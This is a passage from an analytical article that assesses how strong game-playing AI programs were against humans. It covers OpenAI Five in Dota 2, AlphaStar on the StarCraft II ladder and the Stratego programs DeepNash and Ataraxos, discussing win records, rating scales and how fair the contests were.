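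| October 5, 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | Private |
| January 16, 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | Private |
| February 1, 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | Private |
| April 13, 2019 | OG, world champions | 2–0 | Public |

The first two matches used a rule that helped the program. Each hero had its own invulnerable *courier*, a unit that brings items from the shop, while in the normal game at that time a team shared one courier that could die. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that the extra couriers kept delivering healing items, so the program's heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. OpenAI switched to a single courier only days before The International.

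The program then lost to paiN Gaming, a top-18 team that had already been eliminated from the tournament, and to Chinese players who had won an average of about $1 million each. Only three of the Chinese players had ever been on the same team. OpenAI thought the program needed more training and fewer bugs, and did not blame the courier rule for the losses.

The version that played OG had trained with eight times as much total computing power as the August version and won 99.9% of its games against it. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 1,200 points. OpenAI warned that the win rate favored the newer version, because the older one had trained on an earlier release of the game.

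Two wins over OG prove little, but the 12 straight wins since October are better evidence. An equal team would win 12 in a row only about once in 4,100 tries if the games were independent, but games against the same team on the same day are not, and the program changed between matches. Counting each of the four series as one result gives a 4–0 record, which an equal team would achieve 6% of the time. Only one of the four opponents was the world champion.

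### Four days against the public

OpenAI knew that clever opponents could exploit its earlier one-on-one program. To learn whether they could also exploit OpenAI Five, it let anyone play the program online from April 18 to 21, in an event it called the Arena. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams, losing 42.

In 3,140 of those wins, the human team abandoned the game. Berner and colleagues counted these games because people often quit when they were losing, some as soon as the draft went badly, although a few probably left for technical or personal reasons. Without the abandoned games, the program won 4,075 out of 4,117, or 99.0%. The win rate hardly changes, but the implied lead over the average opponent falls from about 890 Elo points to about 800, because small changes in a win rate near 100% produce large changes in the Elo gap. It is also unclear how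 good the average opponent was, since anyone could enter.

Berner and colleagues also write that the program defeated "99.4% of human players" in the Arena. That figure is the share of games it won, and many teams played more than once. Of the 3,193 teams, 29 (0.9%) won at least one game.

Those 29 teams were much closer in strength to the program than the rest. According to GamesBeat, the teams that won at least once won 24% of their games. The program's 76% win rate against them corresponds to a lead of only about 200 rating points. This underestimates its lead over good teams in general, because the group leaves out equally strong teams that happened not to win. GamesBeat also reports that people needed 459 games to get their first win. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* names the first winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand.

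Four teams also accounted for at least 19 of the program's 42 losses. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games and that three others won three in a row. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a paper on contests between people and programs, describes the ten wins as consecutive. A team with a 24% chance of winning each game would have less than one chance in a million of winning ten in a row, so this team had almost certainly found a way of playing that the program could not handle.

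### Tracking the program with TrueSkill

Professionals could not test every new version during training, so OpenAI used TrueSkill, the rating system Microsoft had developed for its online games. OpenAI kept a pool of 83 programs, mostly earlier versions of OpenAI Five. A program that acted at random had a rating of 0, and the version that beat OG had 254. About every two hours, the latest version finished 750 games against pool members of similar strength, and OpenAI updated that version's rating while leaving the pool's ratings fixed. A lead of about 8.3 points meant winning 80% of the games.

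OpenAI then marked on the training curve where the program had begun to beat various human opponents, from amateurs to the world champions. These marks are only "informal context", as Berner and colleagues call them, because no human team played in the pool. Each mark shows that a version with a certain rating beat a certain team in a few games. The team might have been only slightly weaker than that version, or it might have lost to a much earlier version that it never played.

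People had also played the early versions of the program under older rules, but OpenAI rated all of them under the final rules. Versions trained on older releases of the game were therefore rated too low, which makes the program's improvement look larger than it was.

The length of the scale is another reason to treat the ratings with caution. OpenAI's simple hand-written program, which could beat beginners but not amateurs, was rated about 105, roughly 149 points below the version that beat OG. That gap is equivalent to 18 successive steps at an 80% win rate, or roughly 4,300 Elo points. In chess, Kasparov's peak rating was only about 2,050 points above a beginner's. Skill in Dota 2 may cover a wider range, but the pool consisted mostly of related versions of one program, and games between such versions can inflate ratings. DeepMind included human matches in AlphaGo's scale for this reason.

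After retiring OpenAI Five, OpenAI trained a second program from scratch under the final rules. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing power used for OpenAI Five. The new program won over 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG. Berner and colleagues measured it only against other programs, so its lead over human teams is unknown.

### The parts of the game that OpenAI removed

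The 17 heroes allow about 4.9 million pairings of two five-hero teams. OpenAI had the program estimate its chance of winning from each pairing and stored the results in a table. The full pool of 117 heroes allows about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> pairings, far too many for such a table. During the draft, a separate program used the estimates to choose the hero that left OpenAI Five best off after the opponent's strongest replies, the same method Samuel's checkers program used to choose moves. In the first game against OG, OpenAI Five's estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick. These estimates came from self-play and may not have been accurate against people.

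OpenAI had tried to add more heroes. It trained with up to 25 for several weeks, and the new ones reached an MMR of about 5,000, better than roughly 95% of players but below professional level. They were improving too slowly to be ready for OG, so OpenAI dropped them. Berner and colleagues are more optimistic in their paper, because in a small experiment, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. They suggest that a full-sized program could become just as strong with about 20% more training. But the experiment covered only the early stage of training, when a program is still learning basic skills. OpenAI's attempt with 25 heroes is the better guide because it reached the later stage, where the difference between a good amateur and a professional matters, and failed there.

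OpenAI also removed a few items that let a player control several units at once, because supporting them would have complicated the program. This took options away from both sides, but only OG's players had experience using those items.

OpenAI wrote fixed rules, instead of using the network, to decide the order in which heroes improved their abilities, which items they bought and kept ready to use, and how the courier moved. Berner and colleagues think the program would eventually have played better if it had learned to make these choices. That is plausible at the highest level, since a fixed list of purchases cannot respond to what the opponent buys. Earlier in training, however, the rules saved the program from discovering sensible purchases by trial and error.

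### Seven ways in which a contest can be unequal

Canaan and colleagues divide fairness in a contest between a person and a program into seven parts: input, output, experience, knowledge, computing power, psychology and common sense. Critics of the Dota 2 matches focused on input and output.

*Input* means what each side can perceive. OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values at every decision, including the position and health of every unit its team could see. A person sees part of the map on a screen and must click on units one at a time to check some of their details. OpenAI said that it wanted to study strategy, not vision, and that the program got only information a person could also obtain. Drawing the screen for every training game would also have required many times more computation.

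These are good reasons for building the program that way, but they do not make the contest equal. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the program sees everything at once and say they do not believe this distorts the comparison much, but they report no experiment to test this. A program that never has to look for information cannot overlook an enemy who is nearly dead, and it saves time in every fight. Playing from the screen would not make the contest fully equal either, because, as Canaan and colleagues point out, a program could still judge more accurately than a person whether an enemy is within range of a spell.

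OpenAI Five could choose an action 7.5 times a second and took 167 to 267 milliseconds to react to something new, averaging 217. Typical human reaction time in laboratory tests is about 250 milliseconds. OpenAI notes that people in the middle of a game are probably slower, and that reliable figures for professionals are hard to find.

The 33-millisecond difference leaves out much of the program's advantage. A person must notice an event, perhaps on another part of the map, and then move the mouse accurately, while the program detected everything in view and specified its target directly. Canaan and colleagues cite the AI researcher Mike Cook, who saw the program interrupt spells and combine abilities in 2018 in ways that seemed impossible for people, even though its reaction time was supposedly human. They also quote the online magazine Motherboard, which compared the program to a team with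 "programmable mice and telepathy". Tournaments have disqualified people for using programmable mice. Telepathy is an exaggeration, but the five copies did share part of their processed information directly, while human teammates have to tell one another what they are doing.

OpenAI never published a match in which the program had to move a camera and a mouse as a person does, so nobody knows how much its freedom from these limits contributed to its wins. DeepMind put similar limits on AlphaStar in StarCraft II.

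*Experience* was even less equal. A professional who practiced ten hours a day for ten years would have played for a little over four years in total, less than a ten-thousandth of the program's 45,000 years. Canaan and colleagues also ask whether both sides have played under the same conditions. The program had trained only on the reduced game, whereas OG's players had built their careers on the full game, and some of their skill lay in choosing and playing against heroes that the reduced game left out.

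On *knowledge*, the program benefited from human experience through its item and ability rules, and its drafting table held far more pairings than anyone could memorize. On *computing power*, training used about 770 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion calculations a second for 24 hours, and there is no agreed way to compare that with five human brains. The program had an advantage in *psychology* because it does not get tired or nervous in front of an audience. *Common sense* helps people in many games, because they can guess that fire is dangerous and coins are worth collecting, but it probably made little difference to professionals who already knew Dota 2 thoroughly.

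Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would require a program equivalent to "a flesh and blood human". That is true, but it would rule out every milestone in games, including the chess and Go matches. They also mention a more practical standard, which Peter Stone and colleagues proposed for soccer between people and robots. The rules should preserve the essence of the game, so that if the robots win, most people agree that they won at soccer. OpenAI's win over OG partly meets this standard. The players still had to manage gold, fight as a team and guess what was happening in parts of the map they couldn't see, but they drafted from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the draft is an important part of professional Dota 2.

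### High-human or superhuman?

Berner and colleagues say OpenAI Five shows that self-play can achieve "superhuman performance on a difficult task". The encyclopedia's editors list Dota 2 as high-human, with the year 2018. The date explains part of the disagreement. In August 2018 the program beat semi-professionals whom Canaan and colleagues place in the 99th percentile, then lost to professional teams. It was better than most players but worse than the best, which fits the definition of high-human. The editors' date leaves out the program's 2019 wins, including the one against OG.

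The super-human label for the reduced game in April 2019 depends on whether "better than all humans" means at first meeting or after people have practiced against the program. The program won twelve straight games against professional teams, two of them against the world champions, so it was probably better than any team meeting it for the first time. Once thousands of teams could play it as often as they liked, at least one learned within four days to beat it repeatedly, whereas the professionals who played Libratus found no such weakness. If people are allowed to practice, the program was high-human even at the reduced game.

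OpenAI Five could not play 100 of the 117 heroes, so strictly speaking it has no class in the full game, and the super-human label is unsupported there. The nearest evidence comes from training with 25 heroes, which brought the new ones to about the 95th percentile. That would be high-human, but 25 heroes are far fewer than 117. Calling Dota 2 high-human is therefore reasonable if it means that a program plays part of the game extremely well, not that a program has played the whole game at that level.

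### A proposed match with human limits

In November 2025 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, proposed a match that would remove some of the advantages OpenAI Five had. *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok* (Ngo, 2025) quotes a post in which he asked whether xAI's model Grok 5 could beat "the best human team" in 2026 at League of Legends, a rival of Dota 2 that is also played five-a-side with part of the map hidden. T1, the reigning world champions from South Korea, accepted publicly, and a co-founder of Riot Games, the game's publisher, replied that they should discuss it (Sheep Esports, 2025).

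Musk proposed that Grok 5 would watch the game through a camera, see no better than a person with normal eyesight, and react and click no faster than a person. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) describes the speed limit as average human ability, whereas International Business Times Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* describes it as a professional's. The difference matters because professionals are selected partly for speed. The model would also have to learn the game by reading about it and experimenting. The camera and speed conditions restrict input and output, while the learning condition might narrow the gap in experience if xAI limited how much the model could practice.

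Faker (Lee Sang-hyeok), T1's best-known player, discussed the match on Korean television with Lee Sedol, who played AlphaGo in 2016. According to NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話*, Lee Sedol warned that the match would be extremely dangerous for Faker without a limit on the model's reaction speed. Faker agreed that a program able to dodge every attack instantly would make the contest meaningless, and wanted judgment and positioning to decide it. International Business Times Australia reported in April 2026 that nobody had confirmed a date, and there is no confirmed report that the match has taken place.

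## StarCraft II: Grandmaster on the public ladder

The limits that Musk proposed for Grok 5 resemble those DeepMind had already put on AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, after players objected to its first matches. Each StarCraft II player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies, and most professionals specialize in one. A player loses when all of their buildings are gone, usually after about ten minutes.

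### The matches shown in January 2019

On January 24, 2019, DeepMind announced in a live broadcast that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals the month before. One of them then played it again on air.

| Date | Opponent | Score for AlphaStar | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 12, 2018 | Dario "TLO" Wünsch | 5–0 | TLO played Protoss instead of Zerg, his usual race |
| December 19, 2018 | Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz | 5–0 | MaNa played Protoss, his own race |
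| January 24, 2019 | MaNa | 0–1 | AlphaStar had to move a camera to see the map |

In December AlphaStar could play only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map. TLO had practiced about a hundred games as Protoss and, according to Synced (2019), told an interviewer that his level with that race was "not pro level", though still in the top percentile. The win over MaNa is better evidence of AlphaStar's strength, because DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players and an equally strong player would beat him 5–0 only 3% of the time. But DeepMind used a different version of the program in every game, so MaNa could not learn an opponent's habits in one game and exploit them in the next.

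Most of the argument afterwards was about speed, measured in actions per minute (APM). DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement, gives average APMs of 277 for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and attributes the wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking. The averages are a poor guide to effective speed because people repeat many commands that achieve nothing. Five days later, DeepMind added a note explaining that TLO's figure was so high because he used rapid-fire keys. DeepMind also acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

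*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examined these bursts in recordings of the games. In the second game, MaNa's fastest five seconds (615 APM) came early, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and the building that makes them. AlphaStar's fastest five seconds (495 APM) came in the battle that probably decided the game, and most of those actions were precise orders to its units. In 15 tournament games between professionals, players usually peaked at 200 to 350 APM in combat, and Korzekwa was not confident that anyone had exceeded 450 with useful combat commands. AlphaStar sustained more than 500 APM for over five seconds six times.

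These figures are rough because he is not an expert player and judged by eye which actions belonged to a battle. However, he chose human games with fast players, which should have favored the humans in the comparison. His conclusion that AlphaStar's speed substantially influenced the match is more convincing than DeepMind's conclusion that it did not.

AlphaStar also saw everything its units could see at once, while a person sees one screenful at a time and has to move the view. DeepMind therefore trained a version that had to move a camera too. This version reached more than 7,000 MMR on DeepMind's internal ratings and was almost as strong as the one without a camera. In the live game, MaNa beat a copy of it that had trained for seven days, by harassing it in a way it never handled sensibly.

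One game is not enough to tell why AlphaStar lost. Korzekwa suggests that controlling the camera may have been too hard for it, or that it had not trained for long enough. Versions with about the same amount of training had lost 94% of their games against the versions that beat MaNa in December. Or the December versions may have had the same weakness, and MaNa may have needed a sixth game to find it.

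### Tighter limits for the ladder

For the next test, DeepMind changed how the program saw the game and how fast it could act. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), describe three limits:

- The program had to move a camera, and most details of enemy units outside the camera's view stayed hidden.
- It could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, including camera movements. The game may count one such action as up to three, so the cap allows bursts of up to about 790 APM on the game's own counter.
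- It acted about 110 milliseconds after receiving information. It also had to decide in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be slow to react to a surprise.

TLO, who advised DeepMind on these limits, wrote that playing against the new version "feels very fair", but he also co-authored the paper, so his approval is not fully independent. Korzekwa offers some outside support. He checked recordings of games that people believed they had played against the new version and found that its speed peaked at about 380 APM, outside combat.

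DeepMind also tested different caps on how fast the program could act, using a simplified setting. A much tighter cap made the program weaker, but so did a looser one. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that a program allowed to act faster may spend its training perfecting its control of units instead of learning varied strategies. If so, the cap probably did little to weaken AlphaStar, although DeepMind measured strength only against other programs in this experiment.

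AlphaStar still had some advantages over human players. It received a list of units instead of a picture, including details that a person has to infer or remember, such as an enemy unit's armor upgrades. It could also select any group of its own units wherever they were. A 2017 paper by Vinyals and colleagues had described the real challenge as beating the best human players from screen pixels and under strict time limits. AlphaStar played under the time limits but never from pixels.

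### How AlphaStar trained

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top 22% of the ladder and then 16,000 games won by much stronger players. After that, twelve agents trained for 44 days by playing against other programs. Three were *main agents*, one for each race, and nine were *exploiters* that looked for weaknesses in the others.

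Ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies, each beating the one before, so the main agents also played against saved copies of earlier agents and met the hardest ones most often. If a main agent beats an old opponent with probability *x*, the chance of meeting that opponent is proportional to (1 − *x*)<sup>*p*</sup>. With *p* = 2, an opponent it beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time, and one it always beats never comes up.

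### The blind test on Battle.net

In July 2019 Blizzard, the publisher of StarCraft II, invited European players on Battle.net, its online service, to opt in to games against DeepMind's program AlphaStar (*DeepMind Research on Ladder*). Most did. The players did not know which of their games were against AlphaStar. Wins and losses changed their matchmaking rating (MMR) as usual, so they had the normal reason to try. Battle.net's matchmaker chose AlphaStar's opponents, and AlphaStar did not learn from the games.

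DeepMind tested the program at three stages of training.

| Version | Training | Games per race | Starting point | Average MMR | Position among ranked players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Human games only | 30 | New accounts | 3,699 | Top 16% |
| Mid | 27 days against other agents | 60 | New accounts | Not stated | Top 0.5% |
| Final | 44 days against other agents | 30 | The Mid version's rating | 6,053 | Top 0.15% |

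The matchmaker also chose the maps, but only from four of the seven then in use. Blizzard had changed the map pool a few weeks earlier, and DeepMind used only the maps AlphaStar had trained on instead of retraining it. Human players can also exclude maps, as long as they accept at least four.

According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, players saw through the disguise after 50 games, when they noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Recordings of those games showed actions that would be very hard for a person to perform. Opponents who recognized the program could exploit its known weaknesses. DeepMind stopped testing the Mid version while its rating was still rising, then spread the Final version's games over several accounts and switched between them.

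With the games scattered over many accounts, no single account's MMR was a good measure of the program's strength. DeepMind therefore calculated each rating itself, by finding the number that made the observed wins and losses most probable. Blizzard's formula for the chance of beating an opponent, when both ratings are well established, is approximately

P(win) = Φ((*r* − *r*<sub>opponent</sub>) / 568)

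where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. Elo's original bell curve uses 283 instead of 568, so a gap of 400 MMR points predicts about the same result as a gap of 200 Elo points, a 76% score. As a check, DeepMind applied the method to TLO's 200 most recent games and got 6,334. Battle.net's own average for him was 6,336.

The Final version won 61 of its 90 games. The table gives its results for each race. The last two columns apply the formula to TLO and to an imaginary player rated 500 points above him.

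| Race | Games won, of 30 | AlphaStar's MMR | TLO's chance of winning | Chance for a player 500 points above TLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 | 54% | 84% |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 | 69% | 92% |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 | 81% | 96% |

With only 30 games per race, luck would typically shift each rating by about 130 to 150 points. The Protoss version could therefore have been somewhat stronger than TLO, and the order of Protoss and Terran is uncertain. Protoss and Zerg probably did differ in strength, though perhaps by less than the measured 440 points.

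The results are also lower than DeepMind's internal ratings had suggested. In January the company had rated a camera-using version above 7,000 after a week of training. Six months later, with far more training, the best of the three versions reached 6,275 against people. The two ratings are not directly comparable, since the later program had tighter limits and had to learn three races and several maps. The January rating also came from DeepMind's own league of agents, and games between related programs can exaggerate ratings, as DeepMind had found with AlphaGo.

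### What "above 99.8% of players" means

Battle.net divides ranked players into seven leagues, from Bronze to Grandmaster. Grandmaster is limited to 200 players in each region, according to Korzekwa. About 90,000 people on the European server had played enough in the preceding months to have a league, so Grandmaster was roughly the top 0.2% of them.

AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of 90,000 players, which leaves about 180 people ahead of it. The paper's other figure, the top 0.15% on average across the three races, leaves about 135. The number of people ahead is more informative than the percentage, which depends on how many weak players take part. If another 90,000 beginners joined the ladder, AlphaStar would be above 99.9% of players, but the same people would still be ahead of it.

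Percentile ranks also understate differences in rating near the top of the ladder. In the middle, a small improvement overtakes many players. A rating of 3,500 was enough for the top 22%, and another 199 points put the Supervised version of AlphaStar in the top 16%. The Final version was rated about 2,350 points higher still, but this moved it up only another 16 percentage points, into the top 0.2%, which also includes every player between it and the world champion.

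The percentiles in *Levels of AGI* have the same problem. If "skilled adults" means the ranked players in Europe, AlphaStar belongs on the same level as AlphaGo, although AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player and AlphaStar ranked below more than a hundred players in Europe. Korea, where many of the leading professionals play, has its own ladder, so worldwide, even more players were stronger than AlphaStar.

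### How far below the best?

DeepMind's paper gives a ladder rating for only one professional, TLO, who was not one of the best players. MaNa ranked higher, and players such as Serral, the Finnish professional whom Korzekwa calls the top player of the time, ranked above MaNa. The gap between AlphaStar and the best players was therefore larger than the 61 points between its Protoss version and TLO, but its exact size is unclear.

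Tournament ratings cannot fill this gap. Fans usually compare professionals on Aligulac, a statistics site with its own rating scale. According to Guinness World Records' *Highest ever rating in StarCraft II*, the Korean player ByuN reached a then-record 2,587 on it in February 2016. That number can't be compared with AlphaStar's 6,275, because the scales are different and the paper contains no games that would connect them.

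Other evidence is consistent with TLO's rating. David Churchill, a computer scientist who ran an annual competition for StarCraft programs and reviewed DeepMind's paper, told Smithsonian magazine (*A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II*) that AlphaStar had beaten low-tier professionals, which he compared to "beating benchwarmers in the NBA". He also thought that people would adapt to new maps much faster than the program, which had to train on each one. In a comment accompanying DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* announcement (October 2019), MaNa praised the games but said that as a professional he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

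AlphaStar later played one match against a top player, Serral, in a public demonstration at BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention, in November 2019. In a forum thread about the event (franzji, 2019), one member cites posts by TLO for a score of 4–1 to AlphaStar. That member says the match was Zerg against Zerg, but another thought the pictures showed a Protoss player. Serral reportedly could not use his own equipment or set up his keyboard shortcuts, a serious handicap in a game that depends so much on fast, practiced commands. The match suggests that AlphaStar could win games against any player, but like AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol, it was too short to show which side was better, and it is poorly documented.

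### What happens when opponents can prepare

DeepMind used anonymous accounts to measure AlphaStar against people playing normally. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". Ladder opponents met the program once or a few times, usually without knowing they were playing it, whereas a professional preparing for a tournament match studies an opponent's past games and looks for a plan to beat them.

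The recordings suggest that preparation would have helped. Korzekwa describes games in which the suspected AlphaStar accounts trapped themselves behind their own buildings, crowded their units into dangerous bottlenecks, or stuck with a plainly failing plan. These games may have been played by versions earlier than AlphaStar Final. A skilled amateur known as Lowko, who beat one of the accounts during a broadcast, became suspicious only near the end, when his opponent started doing strange things in a lost position.

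OpenAI let the public play OpenAI Five openly and repeatedly in its Arena, but DeepMind never did this with AlphaStar. AlphaStar's rating is therefore a fair estimate of how well it did against players unfamiliar with it, but it probably overestimates how well it would have done against people who had studied it.

### High-human, not champion

AlphaStar's ladder result fits the high-human class better than any other milestone does. DeepMind tested it in the full game against a large population of players with an established rating system, and it ranked above nearly all of them but below the best. The encyclopedia's editors also classify it as high-human and date it to 2019.

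Another table in the same encyclopedia goes further and gives 2019 as StarCraft II's "champion year", which would be right only if a program had beaten the champion or the best players that year. AlphaStar's wins over TLO and MaNa were in 2018, neither man was the champion, and the program played under looser limits. The ladder test put AlphaStar slightly below TLO. The only other candidates are the BlizzCon games against Serral, which cannot support the label. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) also refers in passing to AlphaStar's "superhuman performance", which is true of its speed in the December matches but not of its results on the ladder.

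Experts disagreed in 2019 about how strong AlphaStar was. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that he had not expected AI "to essentially be superhuman in this domain so quickly". In the same article, Churchill said that AlphaStar was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". The published ratings fit Churchill's view better. DeepMind nonetheless considered its StarCraft II challenge complete.

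### Programs since 2019

*TStarBot-X* (2020) describes another team's program for the full game, trained by a similar method and tested against four people ranked Master or Grandmaster, the top two leagues. After 55 days of training, it beat a Grandmaster who had ranked in the top 50 in Korea and China by four games to one. It lost only one match in these tests. This strong result supports the same high-human label, but it shows less than AlphaStar's ladder test because the program had only four opponents, and a high ladder rank does not make someone one of the best professionals.

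Much of the recent research uses language models and tests them against the game's built-in computer opponents instead of people. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) adds a model that predicts the consequences of a planned action, so the program can revise its plan before acting. This raised its win rate against the built-in opponent by 30 percentage points at level 5, 15 at level 6 and 30 at level 7. *JEV-Star* (2026) combines a small model, which picks actions in about 0.4 seconds, with GPT-6, which does the longer-term planning. It won four full games against level 7, the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat, at an estimated cost of $3.71 a game.

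Level 7 is a modest standard compared with the ladder. It appears to be the opponent that DeepMind called "Elite" and rated at about Gold, the third of the seven leagues. In 2019 the version of AlphaStar trained only to imitate people beat Elite in 96% of Protoss-against-Protoss games, but its ladder rating as Protoss was 3,607, more than 2,600 points below the Final version's.

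## Stratego: from high-human to super-human

DeepMind used a ladder again in 2022, when it tested its Stratego program, DeepNash, on the Gravon website. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games and took third place, which puts it in the high-human class. In 2025 a university team's program, Ataraxos, reached the super-human class by beating Pim Niemeijer, the game's most successful player, in a long match with 15 wins, one loss and four draws.

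### Forty hidden pieces

Each player sets up 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a ten-by-ten board, so that the opponent sees only their backs. The players take turns moving one piece, usually by one square. A piece that moves onto an enemy piece attacks it. Both players then see what the two pieces are, and the lower-ranked one usually leaves the board. But the spy captures the marshal, the highest-ranking piece, if it attacks first, and bombs defeat every attacker except miners. A player wins by capturing the flag or by leaving the opponent with no legal move.

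Each battle gives both players information, which can be worth more than the pieces lost. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which DeepNash lost a major and a colonel early on, while its human opponent still had every piece of those ranks or higher. In return, DeepNash had located the opponent's marshal, general, one colonel and two majors. It estimated its chance of winning at 70%, and it won. In another game, it chased a colonel with a scout, one of the weakest pieces. The opponent mistook the scout for the marshal, tried to ambush it with the spy, and lost the spy.

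The poker programs Libratus and DeepStack could search during play because they worked out a strategy for all 1,326 possible hands together. Stratego has about 1.4 × 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements. A computer checking a billion a second would need about three million times the age of the universe to go through them all. Gabriele Farina, one of Ataraxos's developers, says in Zewe (2026), *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, that the poker techniques "definitely could not scale in this setting".

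Games are also long, often hundreds of moves, so a program gets little indication of which moves led to a win.

### DeepNash and third place on Gravon

DeepNash used a neural network to choose each move directly, without search. It learned by self-play, which can cycle through the same strategies, as with AlphaStar. To prevent this, DeepMind's method, *regularized Nash dynamics*, penalizes the program for moving too far from a reference strategy. The penalty makes the learning settle on a strategy, which becomes the next reference. Repeating this moves the program toward an equilibrium strategy, which in Stratego would win at least half its games on average against anyone. Nobody knows how close DeepNash came, because the game is too large for anyone to calculate DeepNash's exploitability.

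DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against the best earlier programs, but those programs had never played above amateur level. DeepMind therefore tested it against people on Gravon for two weeks in April 2022. Perolat and colleagues counted 50 of these matches and excluded three others. Counting those three as losses would lower DeepNash's win rate from 84% to 79%.

Gravon keeps an all-time ranking and a separate one for each year. DeepNash ranked third on both the 2022 list, with a rating of 1799, and the all-time list, with 1778. The two players above it on the 2022 list were rated 1868 and 1831. These are Kleier ratings, which work roughly like Elo ratings.

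Fifty games are too few to rank DeepNash precisely on the Gravon list. Its score of 42 out of 50 is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 71% to 93%, which by the Elo formula means a lead of 155 to 445 points over the average opponent. If a Gravon point is about equal to an Elo point, that range is about four times the 69-point gap between DeepNash and the leader. DeepNash could have been the strongest player on the list or several places below third.

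A larger problem, which Sokota and colleagues, the developers of Ataraxos, point out, is that most players had left Gravon by 2022, and the final ranking for that year has only 25 names. DeepNash's third place was therefore in the top 12%, whereas AlphaStar was in the top 0.2% of about 90,000 ranked players. The all-time list includes people from busier years, but DeepNash never played most of them, so its rating can be compared with theirs only through the few who were still active.

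Sokota and colleagues also argue that DeepNash's opponents had little reason to play their best or look for weaknesses, because they did not know that they were playing a program or that it would play the same strategy in every game. AlphaStar's ladder opponents were in a similar position. Sokota and colleagues were presenting a rival program, but DeepNash's later results support their argument. Vincent de Boer, the former world champion who worked on DeepNash, had written that he expected it to do very well at the world championships. In a demonstration there in 2023, it won 19 games against visitors and lost nine. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players who played it, including Niemeijer.

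DeepNash was therefore high-human. Perolat and colleagues similarly claimed that it had reached "human expert level", although the title of their article said it had mastered the game.

### How Ataraxos searches

Ataraxos also learned by self-play, with one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. Like DeepNash, it was penalized during training, in this case for straying too far from random play. Its developers started with a strong penalty and large changes of strategy and gradually reduced both. If the penalty fell too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then became predictable and stopped learning.

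The main difference from DeepNash is that Ataraxos looks ahead during a game. It does this with a third network, called a *belief network*, which guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. The developers trained it on Ataraxos's games against itself, where they knew what every piece was. To choose a move, the program goes through four steps:

1. The belief network generates a sample of complete arrangements that fit what has happened in the game so far.
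2. For each possible move, the program plays on from these arrangements for 40 moves, using its own network for both sides.
3. It estimates who is winning in each resulting position and averages the estimates for each move.
4. It makes the better moves more likely, but only by a limited amount, and then picks a move at random using the new probabilities.

Ataraxos never has to list every arrangement, because a sample of plausible ones is enough for a good estimate. The limit in the last step is essential. The search assumes that the opponent plays as Ataraxos would, so it can find moves that work only against Ataraxos's own habits. Sokota and colleagues measured the effect in games between programs:

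| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search that ignores how the opponent has played when guessing the hidden pieces | 2148 |
| Search without a penalty for leaving the network's own strategy | 1733 |

The full search adds about 123 rating points, which corresponds to an expected score of 67% against the same network without search. More than half of this gain comes from the belief network, although luck could shift each rating by about 40 points. Search without the penalty performs far worse than no search.

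| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Hardware | 1,024 nodes of Google's TPU chips for two to three months | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for a week, and four more for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Less than $8,000 |

Both costs are estimates by Sokota and colleagues, who relied on a DeepNash developer's memory of how long that system took to train. The estimates cover a single training run and exclude salaries and failed experiments. Even so, the difference is several hundredfold, partly because of a simulator that plays millions of moves a second on graphics chips and partly because training needed about 34 times fewer games.

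### Twenty games against Pim Niemeijer

The match took place in July 2025, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026). The match's design dealt with most of the objections to DeepNash's test. Niemeijer knew that he was playing a program and that it would not adapt to him. The 20 games were spread over three weeks, so he could rest and prepare between them. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. The games were played on Strategus, now the main site for online competition, with its usual clock of 15 minutes and three free seconds a move. Ataraxos took a little over a second a move.

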